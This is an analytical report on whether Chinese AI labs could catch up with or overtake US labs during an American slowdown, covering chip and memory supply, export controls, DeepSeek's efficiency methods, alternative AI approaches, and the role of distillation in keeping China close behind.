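To be useful for training, a chip with strong specifications must also run for weeks alongside thousands of others without failing. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025, failed and had to delay the release, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). DeepSeek and Z.ai have since worked with Huawei on better systems. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 is "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

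#### Fabrication

SMIC, a state-backed company in Shanghai, makes Huawei's processors. Its best mass-production process is the "7-nanometre" generation, several generations behind the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's chips. Each new generation fits more transistors into the same area, so Huawei has to improve its chips without Nvidia's main source of improvement, as the former US official Chris McGuire explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

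China's capacity to make AI processors is less of a problem than it was. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) a month at 7 nanometres or better in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of them. Hindustan Times describes SMIC's capacity as limited and its expansion as slow. Both accounts can be right, because SMIC may make more processors than Huawei can find memory for and still be far from supplying China with as much compute as Nvidia sells.

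The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, compared Huawei with Nvidia using what it considers a very generous assumption, that Huawei would make 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei would then produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That share would fall to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia's output would grow faster.

#### High-bandwidth memory

An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by stacking memory chips beside the processor. South Korean companies dominate the HBM market, and US rules have banned the sale of HBM to China since December 2024.

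Memory is the tightest limit on China's AI chip production in late 2026. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year have Chinese-made memory, and the rest rely on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has started to produce HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output works. If CXMT raised that share to four-fifths, the same factory would produce four times as much usable memory, so supply could grow quickly.

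Epoch does not expect China's domestic chip production to be enough. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. It does not expect China to catch up by 2030. The bank UBS forecasts that domestic companies will supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. This does not necessarily conflict with Epoch's estimates, because Chinese companies could supply nearly all of the Chinese market while it was still short of chips.

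#### Lithography

The most advanced chips require lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML makes them, and the US and Dutch governments have kept them out of China since 2019. SMIC uses older machines, which spoil more chips and need more steps to draw fine patterns.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for the first working chips, and volume production would take longer. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement of United States controls stays mediocre, and in the late 2030s if the United States enforces them firmly and extends them to components. The early-2031 date in romeo's story, which he now doubts, is near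 the start of that range.

Congress is considering bills that would make the later date more likely. One would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers, according to WOKV's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

### Why electricity does not solve the problem

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. This helps because older chips use more power for the same work. Huawei makes up for weak processors by linking hundreds of them into one system, which a country with plenty of cheap power can afford to run.

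But every extra processor also needs silicon and memory. The AI Futures Project noted that Huawei's 384-chip system used about twice the wafer area and twice the memory of an equivalent Nvidia server. Cheap power helps with the extra electricity these systems use, which China can already supply, but it doesn't reduce the memory they need. Qian adds that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, so the national total is a poor guide to how much is available for AI.

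Huawei's data centre at Horinger is in Inner Mongolia, a region rich in coal and wind power. Epoch estimates that the data centre has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Electricity would matter more if China had enough chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that starting up a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, and that speed matters more to its owner than the price of power. If China can connect new data centres faster than America can, it will benefit once its factories can make enough chips to fill them, which on the forecasts above will be in the 2030s.

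### What a US slowdown would change

Forecasts that Huawei's share will shrink assume that Nvidia keeps growing, which might not happen in a slump. If Nvidia's output stayed at its 2026 level and Huawei doubled its own, as in the Council on Foreign Relations' calculation, Huawei's share would rise to 8% in 2027 instead of falling to 2%. Huawei would still need more than three further doublings to match Nvidia's output.

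China would gain faster if it could use the capacity that American customers gave up, though this is an inference. A fall in Nvidia's orders would leave TSMC with idle production lines and Korean companies with unsold memory, but US rules bar both from supplying Chinese AI chip designers without a licence. The November rule also ended a procedure that let factories clear Chinese orders themselves, and TSMC and Samsung have since begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu.

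It is safer to predict that prices would fall. In 2026 American buyers buy the chips that China cannot, and Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet demand this year or next. A slump would turn that shortage into a surplus. This has already happened on a small scale in Asia, where the rental rule has left data centres with spare capacity, according to a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware cites. But those chips are idle because their owners are not allowed to rent them to Chinese labs, so a glut does not help China while the controls hold.

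The United States might loosen its export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has lobbied to sell more chips to China even while Nvidia could sell every chip it made, and the company would probably press harder if its American customers disappeared. ByteDance and Alibaba have shown that there is Chinese demand by applying for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Southeast Asia, about as much compute as all Chinese companies now rent. The Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them. Exporters of the H200 must currently show that sales to China do not come at the expense of American buyers, which would be easier if those buyers wanted fewer chips.

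Washington's response would depend on why the United States had slowed down. After a bust, officials might want to rescue Nvidia, though Chatham House expects that they might tighten controls instead. After a technical plateau, chips would seem less important to national security, which would strengthen the case for selling them. A government that had ordered a slowdown for safety would have the most reason to keep China short of chips, and Qian found that people in Washington already want stricter controls for this purpose. Chinese labs would therefore be most likely to keep their funding, and least likely to get American chips, if the United States had slowed down deliberately.

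Beijing might also refuse Nvidia's chips. Cheap Nvidia chips would take customers from Huawei just as it was trying to expand, and Beijing has already turned away the H200 for that reason. It would probably be more willing to accept them if Chinese labs had a real chance of taking the lead.

There is good evidence that a slowdown would also leave the United States with its existing chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the leading AI start-ups used only a small part of the total. If confidence returned after two years, a lab could rent a large cluster in weeks instead of waiting for new factories. It is an inference that a lab would do this, but few things would stop it. The advantage would fade in a longer slowdown because much of the stock would be obsolete after five or six years.

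Rules limiting US labs' compute would have less effect than one might expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step in capability requires several times more compute than the last, so a lab that gave up a large share of its chips would lose fairly little capability.

### A war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan or a blockade of the island would cut the supply of chips to both countries. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips there, so American labs would soon be limited to the chips they already had. Chinese labs would lose most of their legal, smuggled and rented supply, because it depends on the same factories.

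Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. That figure covers the whole economy and doesn't measure AI compute. China would have one advantage in AI chips, because SMIC's factories are on the mainland. But Huawei now makes less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, so Nvidia's output would have to fall by more than 96% before Huawei's exceeded it. SMIC would also lose access to foreign parts and repairs for its machines.

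If the supply of new chips stopped almost completely, the race would depend on existing chips, and the United States has about seven times as many as China. Chinese production could reduce that advantage only over many years. A Taiwan war would therefore slow US progress without giving a Chinese lab enough compute to take advantage of the slowdown, unless the fighting also destroyed data centres in America or led the US government to take those data centres' chips for the military.

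### When Chinese compute could match a stalled US lab

For a rough estimate, suppose that a leading Chinese lab has a sixteenth of its American rival's training compute at the end of 2026, and that its compute then grows by a factor of 1.9 a year, the rate IFP expects for China's total in 2027. If the American lab adds no compute, the Chinese lab catches up in a little over four years. Without rented chips, the Chinese lab starts further behind and its compute grows by a factor of only 1.7 a year.

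| | US lab adds no compute | US lab adds 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs keep renting chips abroad | Early 2031 | Mid-2033 |
| Chinese labs lose all rented chips | Late 2032 | Mid-2037 |

These dates are probably too early. They extend one year's forecast for up to a decade, and that forecast includes smuggled and imported chips that the US government is trying to stop. The dates in the middle column also depend on an unusually severe slowdown, since the largest American companies could keep buying chips with their own cash even after a bust. A breakthrough in Chinese memory chips or a decision to sell American chips freely to China would make the dates earlier.

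China could get there sooner by pooling its chips. Suppose the American lab stalls with 4 million H100-equivalents, about the most that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined a year earlier. If Beijing gave one project two-thirds of China's total, the share the AI Futures Project once assumed, then under IFP's forecast the project would have about 5.9 million at the end of 2027. Without rented chips, it would have almost exactly 4 million.

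That makes 2028 the earliest plausible date, allowing some months to organise the project. China could meet that date only if a US lab stopped adding compute almost at once, Chinese supply nearly doubled in 2027 or lost little more to the rental rule, and hardware from several makers worked together in long training runs. Beijing would also have to take chips away from the services that earn Chinese labs their revenue, because two-thirds is slightly more than all the compute that ChinaTalk considers fit for frontier training. For a single Chinese company without such help, the earliest realistic date is the early 2030s, and only if the US slowdown lasts that long.

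## Whether other methods could give China the lead

A Chinese lab that has to wait until the early 2030s for enough chips might get to TAI sooner with a better method. It could keep building language models and get more out of each chip, as DeepSeek does. Or it could decide that language models will never lead to general intelligence and build something else, as several Chinese state institutes are trying to do. DeepSeek's efficiency gains are large and well documented, but American labs can copy its methods. A replacement for language models might give China a more lasting lead, but nobody has shown yet that one works.

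### Getting more out of each chip

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce each new token, it uses information from all the earlier ones. It stores this information in the chips' fast memory, in a key-value (KV) cache, to avoid recalculating it. As the text gets longer, the cache grows and each new token takes more work. This makes AI agents expensive to run, because they work through long documents, code and search results.

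*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the lab, describes a method called compressed sparse attention, which takes less compute. The model merges the cache entries of every few neighbouring tokens into one, using weights learned in training. A small scoring network rates each merged entry's relevance to the current token, and the model reads only the highest-rated ones. For a text of *n* tokens, ordinary attention reads *n* entries for every new token, while compressed sparse attention reads only the top *k*, however long the text is. The scoring network still has to scan *n/m* entries, where *m* is the number of tokens merged into each one, but it does so in a low-precision format that takes little compute. The model also keeps the most recent tokens unmerged, since nearby words tend to matter most.

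V4 alternates this method with another that merges much larger groups and reads all the results. With a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro does 27% as much computation for each new token as DeepSeek's earlier V3.2 model and needs 10% as much cache. The smaller V4-Flash does 10% as much computation and needs 7% as much cache. The savings are smaller for short texts.

In September 2026, DeepSeek also reduced the computation needed to read a prompt. A prompt normally passes through every layer of a model before the model starts to answer. V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, but most of the prompt passes through only the first 20. The model calculates the cache entries for the other 20 directly from the output of layer 20, which saves nearly half the computation. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), layers also share cache entries and store most of them as 4-bit numbers. Each token takes up 890 bytes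 in the main cache, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs. A million tokens therefore take up 0.9 gigabytes, compared with about 390 gigabytes at the rate of DeepSeek's first model.

DeepSeek also reduced the time that chips spend waiting for data. Its models are split into many specialised parts, called experts, which sit on different chips, and a chip cannot start work until the tokens it has to process arrive. DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups, so that the chips compute for one group while data for the next is on its way. In DeepSeek's tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, this made models run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use. That should help Huawei in particular, because Huawei makes up for weak processors by linking hundreds of them.

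All these figures come from DeepSeek itself, and they measure the efficiency of running models, not training them. Running models more efficiently helps with training too, because a model that learns by trial and error has to write out many long attempts. It also frees chips that a lab would otherwise need to serve its customers.

There is some evidence that DeepSeek now needs less compute to train a model of a given ability. The lab says that V4.1-Flash, before its final stages of training, is about as good as V4-Pro at reasoning, programming and general knowledge. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, while V4.1-Flash uses at most 16 billion and trained on 45 trillion. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used for each token times the number of tokens, so V4.1-Flash needed a little less than half as much compute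 as V4-Pro. DeepSeek attributes the improvement partly to better training data.

None of this has put DeepSeek ahead. The company estimated that V4-Pro trailed the best models in reasoning by three to six months, and it says V4.1-Flash still performs worse than much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

### Whether a shortage of chips leads to better methods

Greater efficiency gives China an advantage only if American labs don't make the same gains. If a new method doubles what every lab gets from a chip, a lab with ten times as much compute as its rival keeps its tenfold advantage. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) examines whether labs with little compute are generally better at finding such methods.

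Ho thinks that labs with more compute are, if anything, likely to innovate faster. Labs with few chips have a strong reason to economise, and they can take more risks because they lose less when a training run fails. But they also have fewer chips for testing ideas, and Ho notes that AI labs use most of their compute for experiments. The richest labs can also pay for the best researchers. OpenAI and Google, which both had plenty of compute, developed modern language models and the reasoning models that followed. Ho acknowledges that these inventions may not have needed so much compute, but he still counts their origin in such labs as evidence for his view.

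Some methods are also hard to recognise without a large model to test them on. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that help at any scale from methods that help mainly at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives layer normalization as an example of the first kind. It keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, and it sped up the small networks of 2016 as well as today's large ones. Multi-query attention, an early way of shrinking the KV cache, seemed to offer little when researchers tested it on small models in 2019, and it became important only when models grew. A lab that could run only small tests might have discarded it.

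DeepSeek's papers support Ho's view that labs of all kinds copy from one another. The faster reading in V4.1-Flash builds on YOCO, a design that other researchers published in 2024, and its 4-bit cache uses a version of Nvidia's number format. DeepSeek trains its models with Muon, a published procedure that Z.ai and Moonshot also use. DeepSeek also publishes its own designs and its models' weights. It has released a version of its code for overlapping computation with data transfer that runs on Nvidia chips, which American labs have in large numbers. A lab with 16 times as much compute as DeepSeek would free 16 times as many chips by adopting the same method.

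The memory savings may be a partial exception. High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on China's chip production, so a method that needs a quarter of the cache is probably more useful to a Chinese lab than to an American one. The method would not remove the limit, because training a large model takes a lot of memory even without a cache.

To make up for a sixteenfold gap in compute, a Chinese lab would have to double its efficiency four times with methods American labs did not have. It would need to stop publishing them, and even then the ideas would spread as researchers changed jobs. Ho doubts that efficiency can make up for even a tenfold gap, though he does not rule out a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

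Smaller efficiency gains could still matter if American labs had stopped adding chips. If a Chinese lab's compute grew 1.9-fold a year, each doubling of efficiency that American labs failed to copy would let it catch up about 13 months sooner. But even a lab with no money for new chips could afford to copy a published design.

### Brain-inspired AI

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have documented Chinese work on alternatives to language models. William Hannas, who leads the research, previously analysed Chinese open sources for the CIA. His team draws on government plans, scientists' statements and published papers.

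*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of scientists who want to copy the brain more closely than today's neural networks do. Those networks consist mostly of layers of similar units, and training adjusts the connections between them through a computationally intensive procedure called backpropagation. The brain has many types of neuron, specialised regions and connections that change with experience. The scientists hope that copying these features will produce a system that can keep learning without forgetting what it already knows.

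Zeng Yi's laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences is building a platform for general intelligence out of spiking neural networks, in which artificial neurons send one another pulses whose timing carries information. The published results address narrower problems. In a 2023 *Science Advances* paper, Zhang Tielin and Xu Bo present an algorithm that makes a network less likely to forget old tasks as it learns new ones. In another 2023 paper, a spiking network helps several AI agents cooperate.

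Hannas and colleagues looked for more evidence in 63 Chinese papers about language models and general intelligence. They selected 24 as examples of work on the problems that keep language models from becoming general. Judging by the titles, only three of the 24 use brain-inspired methods, while more than half evaluate, adapt or review language models. The search terms favoured papers about language models, so the sample underrepresents brain research. Even so, the team cites no brain-inspired system that performs nearly as well as a good language model across a wide range of tasks.

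### Embodied AI

Embodied AI has wider support in China, including from the national government. Its supporters argue that an AI has to learn by acting in the world. A language model can learn how cups fall only from what people have written or recorded, whereas a robot can push a cup off a table, observe what happens and correct its predictions.

Qian describes how Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, expects this to lead to AGI. The system combines a model that understands language and images with a "world model", which predicts the results of the system's actions. The robot acts and feeds the result back into training, and the improved model acts again. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues that AI needs this kind of experience to surpass humans, because written data contains only what humans have already expressed. Networked robots could also share what they learn.

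China has built much of the necessary equipment. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lists innovation centres in at least eight cities. The Beijing centre has developed a robot platform called Tiangong and a standardised dataset, RoboMIND, that helps a single control system work on different machines. A simulator in Shanghai can train 100 kinds of robot with the same code, and the centre that runs it aimed to collect 10 million records of physical interactions by the end of 2025. Elsewhere, local governments have paid for "boot camps" where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks, some of them remotely controlled by people. Alibaba and its affiliate Ant Group have both released models for controlling robots.

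Beijing's city government plans to deploy about 10,000 embodied robots by 2027. In romeo's story of a Chinese win, 200 million robots gather experience, so even if Beijing met its target, it would have only about 0.005% of that number.

It is much less clear that robots bring general intelligence closer. A robot that learns to sort parcels does not thereby get better at chemistry or programming, and CSET reports no experiment in which physical training improved such abilities. Hannas and colleagues say it is hard to tell how well Chinese robots transfer skills from simulation to the real world. They also acknowledge that the research may only produce more useful robots, since embodiment "will not lead automatically to AGI". Training robots outside a simulator is also slow, because they have to practise in real time.

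Many of these projects also depend on language models. China's industry ministry wants to give humanoid robots a "brain" based on large AI models, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming says a language model can fill this role. Buyers of the Xialan S02, a robot for offices and shopping malls, can choose whose language model runs it. If language models stopped improving, robots like these would lose one of their main sources of progress.

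### The social simulator in Wuhan

The most unusual programme is in Wuhan. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes a "large-scale social simulator" from an institute that Peking University helped to set up there in 2022. The simulator uses data about individuals, groups and public services to model people interacting in a virtual city. The institute's chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, a former professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks that making language models bigger cannot produce general intelligence. He compares China's achievements with these models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

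In Zhu's theory, a general AI needs its own values, which give it reasons to explore, and a rich environment to learn from. The simulator is meant to provide that environment. The AI would help manage the city, learn from how people responded, and then manage it better. The approach also has political appeal because the Communist Party could choose the AI's values.

The institute presented version 1.0 in October 2024. Its developers say the simulator can model a society of millions of people, predict the long-term effects of policies, help the authorities monitor crowds, and give early warning of problems. Hannas and colleagues cite no test of the predictions and no evidence that the AI has become more intelligent by taking part. A simulator could be valuable to a city government, and a threat to the people it monitors, without leading to general intelligence.

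Wuhan does not have much computing power for such an ambitious plan. Its main AI computing centre reached 400 petaflops in September 2024, about as much as 400 Nvidia H100s if that figure refers to 16-bit calculations. The whole city was forecast to have 30 exaflops in 2025, or about 30,000 H100s on the same assumption. That is less than 1% of the Institute for Progress's estimate of China's computing power in 2026.

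### AI that improves itself

Many researchers at leading American labs expect AGI to come from AI that does AI research, starting with programming. Chinese scientists and executives seldom emphasize programming as much when they talk about AGI, but in practice several Chinese labs are taking the same approach as the American ones.

Qian gives the example of the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab. In September 2025, it published a system that records how AI agents use tools in real tasks and feeds the records straight back into training. The institute also says the system discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. That number alone doesn't show whether any of them would improve a large model. MiniMax's claim that AI writes 80% of its new code is hard to interpret too, because programmers may still do most of the difficult work.

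DeepSeek has automated part of its training. For V4.1-Flash, it built software that produces large numbers of practice tasks and the simulated environments for them. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, this stage of training used no new algorithms, and the important changes were all in how the lab produced its data. A Chinese lab could continue this kind of work during a US slowdown.

China's shortage of chips would also limit AI self-improvement, because chips are needed both to run the AI systems doing the research and to run their experiments. Ho expects the labs with the most compute to run more copies of the best models on their own research, which could widen the American lead even if the ratio of American to Chinese compute stayed the same.

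### Whether the United States relies too much on one method

Hannas and colleagues argue that American AI has become a "monoculture", in which companies have put so much money into language models that other ideas get little attention, even at universities. If language models fall short, American labs may struggle to switch, while Chinese institutes will already have spent years working on alternatives with state support. The team compares this support to China's early investment in solar panels, although solar panels, unlike general intelligence, were already a known product. In a separate commentary, CSET recommends that the US government also fund several approaches at once.

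This case rests more on China's stated ambitions than on its achievements. CSET shows convincingly that many Chinese scientists want an alternative to language models and that the state supports them. But it offers little evidence that the alternatives work, and China's leading AI companies still mostly build language models. Tang Jie, for example, says that human-level AI has to be embodied, yet the company he founded plans to focus on programming agents, and DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in robots.

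Chinese interest in embodied AI may partly reflect China's resources. Qian points out that labs without enough chips have a reason to prefer theories in which compute matters less, and a country with many factories has a reason to prefer robots. American labs likewise have a reason to believe in software and scale, because the United States has plenty of chips. Neither preference is good evidence about which method will work.

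The criticism of language models has also become less convincing. In January 2025, Hannas and colleagues wrote that techniques for improving the models' reasoning had not solved the underlying problem. Language models have improved quickly since then, and METR found that progress at Anthropic was speeding up.

American research is also less uniform than the argument implies. Google DeepMind and the start-up World Labs are building world models too. Hannas and colleagues cite AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go, as a success for brain-inspired ideas, but it came from DeepMind, which Google already owned.

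Still, even without strong results, China's other programmes train researchers and collect data that would become much more valuable if language models stopped improving.

### How the cause of the slowdown matters

After a financial bust, language models would still improve with more compute and better data, so China would not need a new kind of AI. Chinese labs could continue on their present course if they had the money. Efficient methods would be especially useful to them, but American labs would also be short of money and would have the same reason to use them.

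China also would not need a new method to take the lead if the United States slowed down deliberately. Chinese self-improvement research would matter most in this case, because Amodei has proposed that labs wait before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Under that proposal, American labs would limit this kind of work while Chinese labs continued it. American labs could keep collecting efficient methods from Chinese papers and apply them when the restrictions ended.

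A technical plateau would be much harder for China to overcome. If extra compute no longer improved language models, methods that save compute would not help much, and Chinese labs would be stuck as well. They would need a method that worked where language models had failed. If progress had instead slowed because each step cost too much, saving compute would still help.

A Chinese breakthrough during a plateau might not give China the lead for long. Ho describes how a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, although DeepMind had released few details. American labs would copy a Chinese breakthrough, and they would have far more chips. Catching up would be harder if the new method depended on experience from millions of robots, because China installs more than half of the world's new industrial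 robots. Embodied AI is therefore the alternative most likely to give China a lasting lead, if it works at all.

The chance that another method gives China the lead can only be a judgement. Suppose that language models have reached a true plateau and that Chinese labs keep trying. A reasonable guess is a 30% chance that somebody finds a method good enough for TAI within ten years. If somebody does, there might be a 40% chance that the discovery is Chinese, and if it is, a 40% chance that China builds TAI before American labs catch up. The overall chance is then about 5%. Someone persuaded by Hannas and colleagues could raise the chance of a Chinese discovery to 65%, but the overall chance would still be only about 8%.

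## How fast Chinese labs would advance without a US leader

If the United States slowed down, most Chinese labs would probably keep building language models, but their speed would depend on how much they now gain from following American labs. Their unassisted pace is how fast they would advance with no US leader to follow, as a share of the normal US frontier pace. Nobody has measured it, because Chinese labs have always had American ones ahead of them. The available evidence is indirect and consists of estimates of how much following helps Chinese labs and what they could do with their own chips and ideas.

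### What Chinese labs gain by following

ChinaTalk calls these gains "drafting", after cyclists who ride close behind a leader to save effort. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* instead compares Chinese labs to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. If US progress stopped, the cycling comparison implies that Chinese labs would still advance, but more slowly, while the water-skiing one implies that they would stop advancing.

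The best-known kind of drafting is distillation. A lab sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the word originally meant training a student model to match the probabilities a teacher model assigned to every possible output. A lab using a competitor's model over the internet usually gets only text, so Interconnects prefers to call the modern practice "training on synthetic data".

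Distillation saves compute because a lab can copy another model's successful solutions without running the failed attempts behind them. American labs now train their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. According to SemiAnalysis figures that Qian cites, reinforcement learning and other training after a model's first stage used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and were projected to use 55% by late 2026. A lab that distills can also choose questions that teach a particular skill, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out.

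A shortage of chips limits these savings. The student model's abilities depend partly on how many answers the lab collects and how much compute it has for training, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, Institute for Progress, 2026) adds that a small model gains less from a much larger teacher. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from universities into industry. But its report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (published in The Straits Times), says the method can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities and mainly helps developers put selected skills into smaller models.

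Chinese labs distil on a large scale, if Anthropic's figures are right. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described a report in which Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic had counted over 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months. Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages in three months, according to 80,000 Hours.

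Chinese labs also save money by waiting to see what works. Epoch AI's Anson Ho compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one lab makes a breakthrough, others know it is possible and put much more effort into repeating it. For example, several labs released reasoning models after OpenAI's o1. Sometimes a leading lab shows others what to work on. A source in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be making self-driving cars.

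Frontier labs pay high prices for new datasets and simulated tasks for models to practise on, and suppliers often sell the same material more widely at lower prices some months later. Chinese labs could not easily replace this material with domestic data. Qian writes that China's industry for this specialised data is at a very early stage, that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and that large Chinese platforms block outside crawlers.

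American labs' secrets also leak through gossip, job changes and spying. A frontier model's weights would be the most valuable thing to steal, since a lab that took them would have the whole model at once. Fist and colleagues say American companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing them.

If US progress slowed, Chinese labs could keep distilling existing American models and buying older training material until they caught up with the best American models. After that, they would have no stronger model to learn from and nobody to test expensive ideas for them.

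### What distillation is worth in months

IFP has made the best-known estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese labs. As ChinaTalk describes it, IFP used past growth in capabilities with compute to estimate how large a lead the top US labs should get from their 16-fold compute advantage. According to Heffernan, IFP measured capabilities with Epoch AI's index. IFP arrived at a lead of about 13 months and estimated that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves it close to the seven months that Epoch AI measured.

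A sixteenfold increase in compute is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three and a quarter months of progress. Distillation therefore helps as much as two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The second step is less certain than the first, because IFP had little evidence for it. It relied on sources such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, which ChinaTalk calls useful but scarce. Hindustan Times describes one such experiment, in which training a small model on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. But DeepSeek owned the stronger model and could use its full reasoning, and the result covers only one subject and a small model. It is therefore weak evidence of how many months a large Chinese model gains from Claude.

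The close match with the measured lead is only weak support, because factors besides compute and distillation should also affect the lead. Other kinds of drafting should shorten it and China's poorer training data should lengthen it, and these effects may cancel out. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole shortens the lead by somewhat more than 6.5 months, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it. That estimate excludes the two months ChinaTalk adds elsewhere for models that US labs hold back, which would bring the gap to 15 or 16 months.

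Other estimates are similar, but they are not fully independent. IFP's August report gives a tenfold compute advantage and an eight-month lead, and says that countering distillation could add about seven months. It attributes the seven months to a "US industry estimate", and American AI companies have an interest in tougher rules against distillation. Saif Khan, who co-wrote the report, told Hindustan Times that a gap of three to six months could almost double. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a much larger figure, contrasting a gap of one to two years with one of four to five. But the larger gap assumes that China has neither smuggled chips nor stolen techniques, so it overstates the effect of drafting alone.

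Some writers think the debate gives distillation too much credit. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict models. The Stanford scholar Graham Webster says Chinese models also contain "real innovation" in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* IFP's estimate is compatible with this because it effectively assumes that Chinese labs use each chip about as well as American labs do.

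### What safeguards have achieved so far

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began hiding more of their models' reasoning and got better at detecting distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests the new measures have reduced the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says testers trying to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek is struggling with the change.

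Both companies are reporting on their own work, and a drop in collected data doesn't show how much less Chinese models learn. If Anthropic's reduction applies to the 180 million messages, a 90% cut would leave 18 million, slightly more than the number that alarmed the company in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.8 million, more than twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, although each message is less useful without the full reasoning. Anthropic doesn't expect the measures to work permanently, and they may cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue, or more than $3 billion a year.

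ChinaTalk thinks programming by AI agents is probably the skill in which Chinese labs have gained most from following US labs. MiniMax focused on this skill and accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report. AI research is mostly software work, so a lab whose models already had this skill would lose less when distillation stopped.

The safeguards could make Chinese labs better prepared for a US slowdown. Hindustan Times reports that some Chinese researchers doubt they should rely on American models, and suggests that US labs may regret cutting them off. A Chinese lab that spent 2027 learning to manage without distillation would advance faster on its own in 2028.

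### From a distance to a pace

IFP's 13-month figure measures a gap and doesn't directly measure speed, since a lab can stay 13 months behind another while advancing just as fast. If the end of distillation set Chinese labs back once, by six or seven months, they could in principle advance at the normal US pace afterwards. Whether they would depends on how quickly they add chips and improve their methods.

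A rough calculation, offered only as an illustration, turns IFP's figures into a pace. IFP expects China's total compute to grow by a factor of 1.9 in 2027. That is a little under one doubling, so it is worth about three months of normal US progress. More chips alone would therefore give Chinese labs a quarter of the normal pace. Better methods and data would have to supply the rest:

- If they doubled what a lab gets from each chip once a year, the unassisted pace would be about 0.5.
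- If they did so twice a year, it would be about 0.8.
- To reach 1, Chinese labs would need nearly three doublings, or a sevenfold gain every year.

DeepSeek's results suggest a figure near the top of the range. Its V4.1-Flash roughly matched the base abilities of V4-Pro after about five months, with a little less than half the training compute. At that rate, the unassisted pace would be about 0.9. But these are one lab's claims about one pair of models, and the lab could still benefit from following US leaders at the time.

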